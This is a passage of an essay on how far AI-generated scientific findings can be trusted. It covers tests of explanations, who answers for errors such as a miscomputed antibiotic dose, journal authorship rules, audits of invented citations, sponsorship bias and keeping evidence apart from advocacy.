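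Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* using Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The rule described a relationship between things, just as "a grandparent is a parent of a parent" does. Participants could not work out the rule from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given Metagol's version.

A true explanation can still fail this test. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai and colleagues taught people to play a simple game with the help of rules that a program had learned. People did better with rules simple enough to follow. With rules that were too complex, they did worse than people who had no help.

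The same approach could expose the empty explanations in the gene example. Researchers could give one group of biologists the system's explanation and another group only the data, then ask both to predict what will happen when an experiment blocks the gene. If the explanation is just a plausible story, the first group should do no better than the second. The correct answers should come from the experiment, not the AI system, because people can learn a false rule and apply it perfectly.

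An explanation can pass this test without describing how the system reached its conclusion. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and still give good reasons for it. It matters more to readers that the reasons are true than that they accurately describe the system's reasoning. However, some true findings may be too complex for anyone to learn in this way. Those would need other evidence, such as a clinical trial.

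### Human scientists oversell too

Human scientists also invent reasons after the fact and exaggerate their results, so it may seem unfair to demand better of AI. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers discuss no limitations. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, 54% of the original abstracts contained at least one broad generalization, though some of these may have been warranted. The human summaries that did so well came from experts writing for other experts. University press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have done much worse.

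AI explanations have largely the same faults as human ones, so AI should be compared with real scientists rather than an ideal one. One difference is that if millions of people get their summaries from the same model, they may all miss the same caveat. Human science writers exaggerate in different places, so a reader who sees several accounts of a study may notice that they disagree.

People and models are also corrected differently. Mo points out that people who give unreliable explanations can be questioned by colleagues, lose their reputation or be excluded from science. A model can answer questions, but it has no reputation to lose. If one user persuades it to withdraw an exaggerated claim, it may still make the same claim to the next user.

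Models are easier to correct than people. Researchers can test thousands of a model's summaries under controlled conditions, and a developer who finds a fault can change the model for everyone at once, whereas nobody could change the writing habits of a whole profession that quickly. But this helps little unless someone measures how much the model exaggerates and the developer has a reason to reduce it, even if users prefer more confident summaries.

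## Who answers for an AI-generated finding that is wrong?

People usually check a claim more carefully if they will have to answer for it. Gautam and colleagues define accountability as requiring identifiable people to explain and justify a system's actions to others who can demand corrections and impose penalties.

A doctor who cannot check a published drug dose can still infer that the pharmacologist behind it probably took care, because she would lose her reputation if it were badly wrong. If a patient reacts badly, the doctor can ask her how she reached the figure. If she made a mistake, she has to correct it, and if she was negligent, she may lose her job and her employer may have to compensate the patient. Although the dose could still be wrong, this accountability discourages careless work and helps the doctor learn of errors, so his trust is more likely to fall if the work gets worse.

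### Why a model cannot answer for a finding

An AI model can produce an explanation when asked and rewrite a faulty report. But King points out that nobody can dismiss it, take away its professional licence or send it to prison, and that it cannot accept legal liability or compensate anyone it harms.

Training penalizes a model by making answers that score badly less likely, which can make the model more careful in general. However, the developer chooses which errors to penalize, usually before anyone has relied on the finding. A patient who received the wrong dose because of a wrong finding cannot impose the penalty, and retraining the model does not pay for her treatment.

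So people have to answer for what the model produces, even if Koskinen is right that nobody fully understands it. King thinks responsibility should depend on who controlled the action, who knew of the risk or could have foreseen it, who could have prevented the harm, and who had a formal duty to do so. He rejects the simplest rule, which would blame the last person to act, because the people involved know and control different things. A developer may know of a weakness that users cannot see, an institution may approve a system without arranging any supervision, and a user may ignore a clear warning.

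### A responsibility map for a wrong dose

Suppose a hospital's AI agent analyses patient records to find the best dose of an antibiotic. Half the records come from a second hospital, which lists weight in pounds, but the agent reads every weight as kilograms. Patients at both hospitals did well on 10 milligrams per kilogram. The agent calculates a dose of about 4.5 for the second hospital, because there are 2.2 pounds in a kilogram. It reports the average, 7.3, and a nearby clinic adopts it. A 70-kilogram patient there should get 700 milligrams but gets about 510, and her infection returns.

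The clinic doctor who wrote the prescription was the last person to act. She had never seen the records and had no reason to suspect the units.

King proposes that institutions draw up a responsibility map before they use an autonomous system. It names the people who hold each of seven duties, and it needs to be clearer the more autonomous the system is and the harder its actions are to reverse. For the antibiotic, it might look like this:

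| Duty | Who holds it | What it requires in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the work | The hospital's research director | Decide whether the agent may combine the two sets of records, and whether its results may guide treatment |
| Monitor the run | The data scientist operating the agent | Notice that half the patients seem to weigh more than twice as much as the others |
| Verify the conclusion | A statistician who did not run the analysis | Recalculate the dose from the original records of some patients at each hospital |
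| Suspend the system | The data scientist or the chief pharmacist, each acting alone | Stop the analysis, or stop the use of its result |
| Investigate failures | The patient safety officer | Find out where the error entered and who could have caught it |
| Report incidents | The chief pharmacist | Warn patients, the agent's developer and every clinic using the dose |
| Bear legal and ethical responsibility | The hospital | Withdraw the result and compensate the patient |

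The map is most useful before anything goes wrong, because the statistician knows that the check is her job and cannot assume that somebody else has done it. After an error, the map gives investigators a place to start, but it does not settle how to divide the blame. The developer should bear much of the blame if it knew that its agent often confused units and did not disclose this, but most of the blame moves to the hospital if the data scientist ignored a clear warning from the developer.

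The hospital's map also doesn't bind anyone outside the hospital. The developer must cooperate with an investigation only if a contract or the law requires it. The chief pharmacist cannot warn a clinic that found the dose in a published paper, because she doesn't know the clinic is using that dose. Readers of the paper need a guarantor, meaning a named person or institution that answers for the result and, if it is wrong, corrects it and bears the consequences.

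### What authors promise

In science, authors usually answer for what they publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets out four requirements for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. The corresponding author should also remain available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data.

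ICMJE says that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It lets human authors rely on one another, as Hardwig's physicists did, if they have confidence in their co-authors' integrity and know who is responsible for what, but it tells them to review and edit AI output carefully themselves. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added in January 2026, requires editors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI as well.

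In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Springer Nature also bars language models from authorship because they cannot be accountable. *Authorship and AI tools*, a position statement from the publishing ethics body COPE, adds that a program cannot declare a conflict of interest because it is not a legal entity. The rules differ more on disclosure. Springer Nature exempts AI-assisted copy editing, whereas ICMJE wants authors to report help with writing. JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, is stricter about some uses. Its August update forbids authors to generate references with AI or to use AI-altered clinical images unless the images are part of a disclosed research method, according to RheumNow (2026).

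arXiv's rule is that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were generated. Research Information reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, restated this in May 2026 and warned that authors who submit unchecked AI output could face a one-year ban. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. An author who deletes the note but never checks the analysis may therefore escape.

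Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). If few offenders are caught, authors have less reason to check their references. As a rough illustration, suppose that checking a paper's references takes two hours, that one paper in ten contains an invented reference, and that a ban sets an author back the equivalent of 200 hours of work. If arXiv catches half of the papers with invented references, an author who skips the check loses 10 hours on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 200), which is more than the check would have taken. If arXiv catches one in fifty, the average loss is only 0.4 hours, and an author who cared only about her own time would skip the check.

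### Two kinds of paper without a human author

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published mathematics that does not fit these rules. OpenAI does not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. Engadget reports that the outside experts who explain the October results get credit for their own explanations. The computer science group includes the scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some problems are, which OpenAI's model had disproved. They can reasonably answer for their account of the disproof, but that does not make them guarantors of the original manuscript. The physics committee said that releasing OpenAI's material was not an endorsement.

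That leaves OpenAI as the guarantor of the manuscripts. It gave up academic credit but not the publicity, so a false theorem would still embarrass it. However, authors earn credit partly by accepting duties, such as citing the work they build on, and OpenAI handed that duty to the expert groups. The Yang–Mills proof gave inadequate credit to earlier work, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI needed to take on that duty before the announcement.

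On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. Claude's counterexample settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem by proving that not every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

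The byline shows where the argument came from. Listing only employees who had contributed little would have misled readers in a different way. But if a mathematician finds that the paper overlooks earlier work, Claude cannot take responsibility for correcting it. Anthropic and the researchers who confirmed the argument can, so they are the candidates for guarantor. The byline is much less worrying here than it would be on a medical paper, because readers have the proof checkers and do not need anyone's promise that the logic is valid.

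King offers a good compromise, which is to give an AI system a permanent, citable identity in the record of who contributed what, describe how much it did and on whose initiative, and keep human guarantors for the paper. To follow this, Anthropic could name Claude as the source of the argument and an employee as the person who answers for it, and OpenAI could name a guarantor for each manuscript.

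### How often authors fail to check

Naming a human author does not ensure that the author has checked anything. References are a good test of whether the author has, because anyone can look them up.

The most careful count of invented references, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that they scanned 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and early in 2026, over roughly seven weeks, it reached one in 277. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, and all 18 were attributed to real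 urologists. The team's software was right about 91% of the references it flagged. If that rate applies to the final count, around 360 of the 4,046 references may be real.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much larger estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They looked for references whose titles matched no known work, and attributed the increase since chatbots became available to AI. They estimated 146,932 AI-invented references for 2025 across arXiv, two other preprint sites and PubMed Central, the medical archive that Topaz's team used. Their estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone was 8,140, about twice what Topaz's team found in three years.

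The two studies counted different things. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team verified only references with a standard identifier, which many invented references may lack. Zhao and colleagues included references without one, but their method cannot show which ones AI invented. Some of the increase could have other causes, such as companies that sell fraudulent papers. The Lancet figure is better for showing that particular papers are faulty, and the larger figure is better for judging the scale of the problem.

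AI researchers make the same mistake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The data came from GPTZero, an AI-detection company with an interest in finding such cases, though its staff checked each one by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference.

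Most of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two invented references, so a few dishonest authors do not explain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that the problem was worse in small teams and among authors with few earlier publications. This could be because people with less reputation to lose take less care, but inexperienced authors also know the literature less well and may not recognize an invented title.

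An invented reference shows that a paper's authors cited something they cannot have read. This gives readers a reason to doubt the checks they cannot see, though it does not show that the paper's finding is false. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that invented references can amount to misconduct under US federal rules when citations serve as a paper's data, as they arguably do in a review of earlier studies.

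### A retraction in eleven days

Correction can be quick when someone notices a fault and the authors have to respond. On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been exposed to a forest fire. A tape measure at the top showed their size. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, noticed that the numbers on the tape were in an impossible order.

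Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) quotes the retraction notice of 29 April, in which the authors said they had used an AI tool to move the ruler and had not known the journal's policy. One of them, Xiangdong Mu, said they had placed the ruler crookedly during an emergency and only wanted a neater picture. He said they had sent the journal their original images.

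Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man's Lungs Exposes an Even Darker Side* (2026) carries an editor's note that neither the journal nor the authors have said the clinical findings were wrong. One reader of Retraction Watch thought a correction with the original photograph would have been fairer. That is reasonable, but the tool had changed the ruler, which was the picture's evidence of size, and readers could not tell from the published image what else it had changed.

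In this case the authors were careless, and the journal partly failed because it missed a visible fault. The rest of the process worked. Someone could object in public, named people had to explain themselves, and the journal withdrew the image after eleven days. By contrast, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with invented references when Topaz's team did its audit.

### Can complete logs replace sanctions?

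Mo argues that automatic logs of an AI agent's work can replace social accountability. An agent has no reputation to lose, but others can use the record of its data and experiments to trace how it reached its conclusion.

She is right that a technical check can sometimes replace accountability. Her example is a project in which DeepMind's neural networks found patterns in the mathematics of knots and mathematicians then proved theorems about them. Nobody had to hold the network to account, because the proofs could be checked directly.

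Outside mathematics, a log can help people explain and correct an error, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for errors. In the antibiotic case, a complete log would show that the agent never converted pounds to kilograms. The statistician could find this in minutes, but the patient would still get the wrong dose if nobody checked the log.

The invented references are good evidence for this objection. Any reader can see a reference list, and checking a reference takes far less skill than checking an agent's log. Yet Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Editors and reviewers who miss faults in a list of 50 references are unlikely to find them in a log of 50,000 steps unless they have some reason to try.

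In addition to logs, Mo wants papers to name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. She admits that detailed logging costs money, threatens privacy and may discourage researchers from trying unpolished ideas. Logs work better when they support sanctions than when they replace them. They make it harder for a data scientist to deny seeing a warning, and they protect her from blame if she never received it.

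### When a human check is real

King thinks a real reviewer of AI-generated results needs enough time, information, competence and authority to intervene. He warns that if an institution only has someone nominally approve each result at the end of an automated process, it creates an illusion of accountability. This can make matters worse, because readers are less cautious when they see a signature and the institution has someone to blame.

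The statistician in the antibiotic case could lack any of these. If she has to approve 60 results in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. If she sees only the final report, 7.3 milligrams per kilogram may look plausible, so she needs the original records. She also needs to know what faulty data look like. King fears that this skill will become rarer, because junior scientists learn it through routine work that AI is taking over. Finally, she needs the power to refuse without risking her job. If the hospital has already promised the clinic a result and her manager resents delays, she may see the error and approve the dose anyway.

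No institution can give every result this much attention. Mo recommends automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review for claims with high stakes. In her example, a laboratory's AI system suggests 10,000 compounds, and 1% of the suggestions reflect quirks in the data instead of real biology. A reviewer who examines 100 at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of these, and one who examines 300 has a 95% chance. But even the second reviewer would see only 3 of the 100 bad suggestions on average. A laboratory can therefore learn from sampling that it should stop and investigate, but it cannot learn that a particular compound is sound, so a dose that doctors will give to patients needs a full review.

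Outsiders can ask how often an institution's reviewers refuse to approve a result and what happens when they do. The institution can also plant a few known errors in the work it sends reviewers and publish how many they catch. If reviewers miss most of the errors, their approval should add little to anyone's confidence in the finding.

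## How can evidence be kept apart from advocacy?

A reviewer can check every number in a report and still approve a conclusion that the numbers do not support, especially one about what a government should do. King therefore asks for a visible separation between scientific evidence and institutional advocacy. Reports often mix what somebody observed, what the authors infer from it, what they recommend, and what their institution stands to gain.

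### An announcement taken apart

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for customer service staff. Its own AI system analyses a trial of the assistant, and the company announces: "AI analysis finds that our assistant raises output by 12%. Regulation would put these gains at risk, so lawmakers should wait." The proposed law would make companies test such assistants for harmful advice before selling them. With the four layers visible, the announcement might look like this:

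| Layer | What the company could have written |
|---|---|
| Observed | Over eight weeks, 200 staff who used the assistant closed an average of 56 cases a day, and 200 who did not use it closed 50. Managers chose who used it. |
| Inferred | We think the assistant caused most of this 12% difference, but managers may have given it to their better staff. We do not know whether other companies would see the same gain. |
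| Recommended | Lawmakers should wait, because we think losing some of this output would be worse than the harm untested assistants might do in the meantime. We did not measure that harm. |
| Gained | We sell the assistant. The tests would cost us about $4 million and delay our next version by six months. |

Different people are qualified to judge different rows. Anyone with the company's records can check the case counts. A statistician can judge whether the assistant caused the difference, and would probably ask for a new trial that assigns the assistant at random. The recommendation depends on how much the harm matters compared with the output, and the company has no more authority on that than the customers who receive the advice. Readers can use what the company gains to decide how carefully to check the other rows, but it isn't evidence for or against them.

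Even the observation depends on what we choose to count. Suppose assisted staff closed 56 cases a day and the others closed 50, a gain of 12%, but customers reopened 10% of the cases closed by assisted staff and 4% of the others. If we count only the cases that stayed closed, assisted staff settled 50.4 a day and the others 48, a gain of 5%. Both figures are true, but the company has an obvious reason to prefer 12%.

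The words "AI analysis finds" may also make the result sound more neutral than it is. The company chose the question, the data and the measure of output, and it chose to publish the analysis. What Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of objectivity could lead readers to forget these choices.

### How sponsorship shapes findings

The best evidence that interests shape findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published the review, and this edition was still current in August 2026.

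Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to have them. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). Their conclusions were 17% less likely to agree with their own results (2% to 30%), which suggests that some of the bias enters when results are interpreted. There was too little evidence to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed on harmful side effects.

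Lundh and colleagues could not explain the bias with the standard checks. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who relied on these checks would have had no reason to trust the sponsored studies less.

Lisa Bero, senior author of a review of industry funding in drug studies, called its findings "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Scientists with no product to sell can also claim more in a press release than in a paper.

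The review could not rule out an innocent explanation, which is that companies may sponsor trials of the drugs they expect to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials comparing them that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

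Across all the drugs, Oostrom estimates that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, and was 73% more likely to come out as the best drug in the trial. Most of the effect arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the maker's drug had done well. That would help explain why the standard checks miss the bias. They examine one study at a time, and a well-run trial has no visible fault even if the company has left three others unpublished.

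The effect became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline. The pattern also persists. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. That comparison, unlike Oostrom's, does not hold the drugs constant.

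Sponsors also influence which questions get studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% of which concerned lack of physical activity and only 10% highly processed food. Even if all of those projects were accurate, the public would have learned more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

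### How far this carries over to AI companies

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI companies, so discounting their reported results by 49% would be a mistake. There are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller bias than in medicine.

Sponsor bias could be larger for AI than for drugs because testing software is cheap. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, and its sponsor normally has to register it. An AI company can try its product on 20 kinds of work in a week and announce only the one where it did best, and no public register would list the other 19 results.

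Some AI results leave little room for bias. A sponsor cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof, although the sponsor can describe the theorem misleadingly, as happened with Yang–Mills. Sponsorship bias also seems to vary in strength between industries. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, says that sponsorship bias is not necessarily greater in food-industry studies, though it cites research on artificially sweetened drinks as a case where sponsorship did favour the industry's position.

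Animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that company-sponsored studies reported smaller benefits. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies reached a conclusion in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that chance could just about explain. One plausible reason for the smaller benefits is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose money if it overestimated the drug. For the same reason, an AI company's internal measurements may deserve more trust than the claims it makes when launching a product.

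The remedy applies here more readily than the numbers do. Before the trial, the company in the example could have registered its plan to count cases that stayed closed and promised to publish the result whatever it was.

### The mathematicians' warning

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which 16 researchers wrote and the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, raises a similar worry about AI companies. It warns that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts on "market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate them. News reports then tend to exaggerate the importance of the AI system and neglect the human work it built on. The public may also treat success on particular mathematical problems as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general, which is an instance of Lee's false ascent. The Declaration advises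 policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

One example is OpenAI's announcement two weeks earlier that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026) points out that news organizations reported on the same day that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI published a paper and comments by independent mathematicians, but not the prompts, the training data or the amount of computing used. Rodrigo Ochigame, who co-wrote the Declaration, complained that the public got "a flashy promotional video" while the information needed to judge the result's scientific meaning stayed secret.

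Mathematicians have criticized Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI for this. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but the system's methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal for more than a year.

The companies also have a reasonable case for announcing results before peer review is over. If DeepMind had waited, mathematicians would have had a year less to prepare. OpenAI wrote in September that the pace of its model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and that it was discussing how to inform the field so that mathematicians could prepare and adapt. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) reports that the company also said AGMAI would give mathematicians "a voice in how we move forward".

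The claims about capability have held up better than a reader of the Declaration might have expected. Within six months, AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and several others of similar fame. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but not evidence that it is false. Policymakers would have done well to take the advice as a reason to ask a mathematician, but would have been badly wrong by the autumn if they had concluded from it that AI was weak at mathematics.

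The Declaration contains all four layers too. It observes how companies announce results, infers that this endangers proper evaluation, and recommends regulating the AI industry and publicly funding laboratories independent of the industry. Mathematicians would gain from some of these proposals. The Declaration is at least open about being a call to action, and it states its values before its recommendations.

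Evidence and advocacy are harder to separate in some later criticism. After OpenAI's large release of manuscripts in October, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". In the same statement, the association mentioned lawsuits against OpenAI and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, but it did not identify an error in any of the proofs. People may have good reasons to object to a company's conduct, but those reasons do not affect whether its theorems are true.

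### OpenAI's economists

A company has more freedom in economic research than in mathematics, because no proof checker like Lean can verify a claim about jobs. In December 2025, WIRED reported a dispute over whether OpenAI's economic research had drifted into advocacy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* summarizes the allegation that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left OpenAI in September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left.

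OpenAI told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on both the disruption AI might cause and its benefits. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued in a message to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI should also build solutions to the problems AI raises. That is a sensible view of a company's role, but it leaves open whether OpenAI held back findings.

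The evidence for the allegation is limited. It comes mainly from one internal message and anonymous sources, and it does not show that any published study was wrong. Critics have sometimes gone beyond this evidence. Futurism's *Closed Book* says that Cunningham accused the team of acting like a "propaganda arm", a more serious charge than advocacy. If the allegation is true, however, the fault is the one that mattered most in Oostrom's drug trials, and a reader could check every paper the team published without finding anything wrong.

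OpenAI has since started to involve more outsiders. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes a programme to fund external research on how AI affects workers and firms. OpenAI also brings academic economists onto its team part-time to lead their own work. How much this helps separate evidence from advocacy depends on who chooses the questions and whether the economists can publish results the company dislikes.

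Keeping evidence apart from advocacy also depends on whether enough economists stay outside AI companies. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired leading economists, and that total pay for senior researchers at AI laboratories can reach $925,000 a year. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu said he hoped the companies did not want economists only to promote their views or amplify the hype. Even economists who stay at universities may think about their next job when they write about a possible employer.

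Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, says the way to avoid hype is to look at the data. In the Indian Express interview *India is poised to lead global AI adoption*, he cites 100 million weekly users in India and adds that the productivity gains people talk about will take longer to spread through the economy. This is a good example of keeping an observation apart from an inference. But the interview's headline is a forecast that would benefit OpenAI if Indian businesses believed it.

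The company would do more to settle the dispute by listing every economic study it had started, and explaining why it didn't publish any it dropped, than by giving further assurances. Companies that publish such lists could leave out details that reveal trade secrets or customers' data.

### Why full separation is impossible

Some philosophers argue that scientists cannot keep values out of their findings even if they have nothing to gain. The best-known version of this argument is Richard Rudner's 1953 article *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. Rudner's example was that we should demand more evidence before accepting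 that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose an AI system estimates a 10% probability that a new painkiller damages the liver. Someone has to decide whether to report the drug as a liver risk. It makes sense to issue a warning if the expected cost of missing real damage is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

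probability of damage × cost of missing it > probability of no damage × cost of a false alarm

A regulator and a manufacturer are each assessing whether a painkiller damages the liver. The regulator thinks missing real damage would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so she should issue a warning whenever the probability of damage is above 5% (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). The manufacturer thinks it would be only four times as bad, because a false alarm would keep a useful drug from people in pain, so its threshold is 20% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the probability is 10%, the regulator reports a liver risk and the manufacturer reports that the evidence does not establish one, even though they have the same data and neither has made an error of reasoning.

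Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the 10% and let other people decide what to do about it. This is good advice, and it would remove most of the disagreement between the regulator and the manufacturer. But as Rudner had already pointed out, a scientist who reports a probability of 10% must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept that figure.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how such decisions enter earlier in the research. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed about which of the same liver slides contained tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. In the painkiller case, the estimate might fall from 10% to 4% if the system had learned from slides on which borderline damage counted as healthy. That would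 put it below even the regulator's threshold, and a reader who saw only the 4% would not know that anyone had chosen how to classify borderline damage.

AI systems make these choices very quickly, often because of a default setting that nobody thought of as a value judgement. So the argument seems right, but it does not follow that evidence and advocacy are the same. According to Douglas, scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. Because patients could die, a scientist may demand strong proof that a drug is safe, but she must not conclude that it is safe because her employer needs the sale.

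Outsiders can sometimes tell evidence from advocacy by comparing how a report treats good and bad news. If a customer service company accepts a 12% gain from one trial in which managers chose who used its AI assistant, but dismisses equally strong evidence of harmful advice as preliminary, it is probably setting its standards to suit its interests. A company can have legitimate reasons for using different thresholds, but it should be able to state them.

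### Brokers, panels and declared values

Roger Pielke accepts that science and politics mix, and asks what role a scientist should take. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he contrasts an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choices to one, with an honest broker of policy alternatives, who tries to clarify or expand them. A broker would tell lawmakers what is likely to happen if they wait, if they require testing for every assistant, or if they require it only for those that give medical or financial advice. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which people present a political preference as though the science required it. The original announcement about the assistant does this when it uses "so" to go from the 12% figure to a political preference.

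Brokers still have to choose which alternatives to describe, and a company that sells the product is badly placed to make that choice. Pielke thinks the role usually suits a committee with varied members better than an individual. A company may be more honest if it advocates openly.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the largest attempt to put something like this into practice. Under its rules, reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In 2018, for instance, it reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. The IPCC thus told governments what the goal would require and left them to decide whether to pursue it. An AI company could write in the same way: "If only half of the staff used our assistant, they would close about 5% fewer cases than if everyone used it."

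The rule doesn't make the summaries fully neutral, because governments approve them line by line and so have some influence over which facts appear. The rule may also have a drawback. According to a commentary from Massey University, scientists' reluctance to advocate has left room for interest groups whose positions may have little evidence behind them. For AI, these groups could include the companies that develop it.

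Another reply is to declare the values openly, as in the rewritten announcement, which states that the company would rather risk some harm than lose output. A reader who disagrees with those values can then accept the case counts and reject the recommendation. This works well for a few large choices but less well for the hundreds of small ones in a long analysis. Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, some advisers earned more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest, and the people they advised did not discount their advice enough to compensate.

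Stephen John suggests instead that scientists who speak to the public should use a fixed, demanding standard of evidence, so that people with very different values can all rely on what they assert. That would protect readers from the 12% claim. But scientists would also have to say nothing about the painkiller, because a 10% probability of liver damage is far from established, even though most patients would want to know about it.

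It seems best to combine these by reporting the probability, stating the threshold and the reason for it, and showing whether a different threshold would change the conclusion. Doing this for the painkiller takes two sentences.

### Does advocacy make scientists less credible?

Scientists often avoid recommending anything because they fear that people will stop believing them. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens in an experiment they ran in the summer of 2014 and published in 2017. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* explains that participants read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a particular policy.

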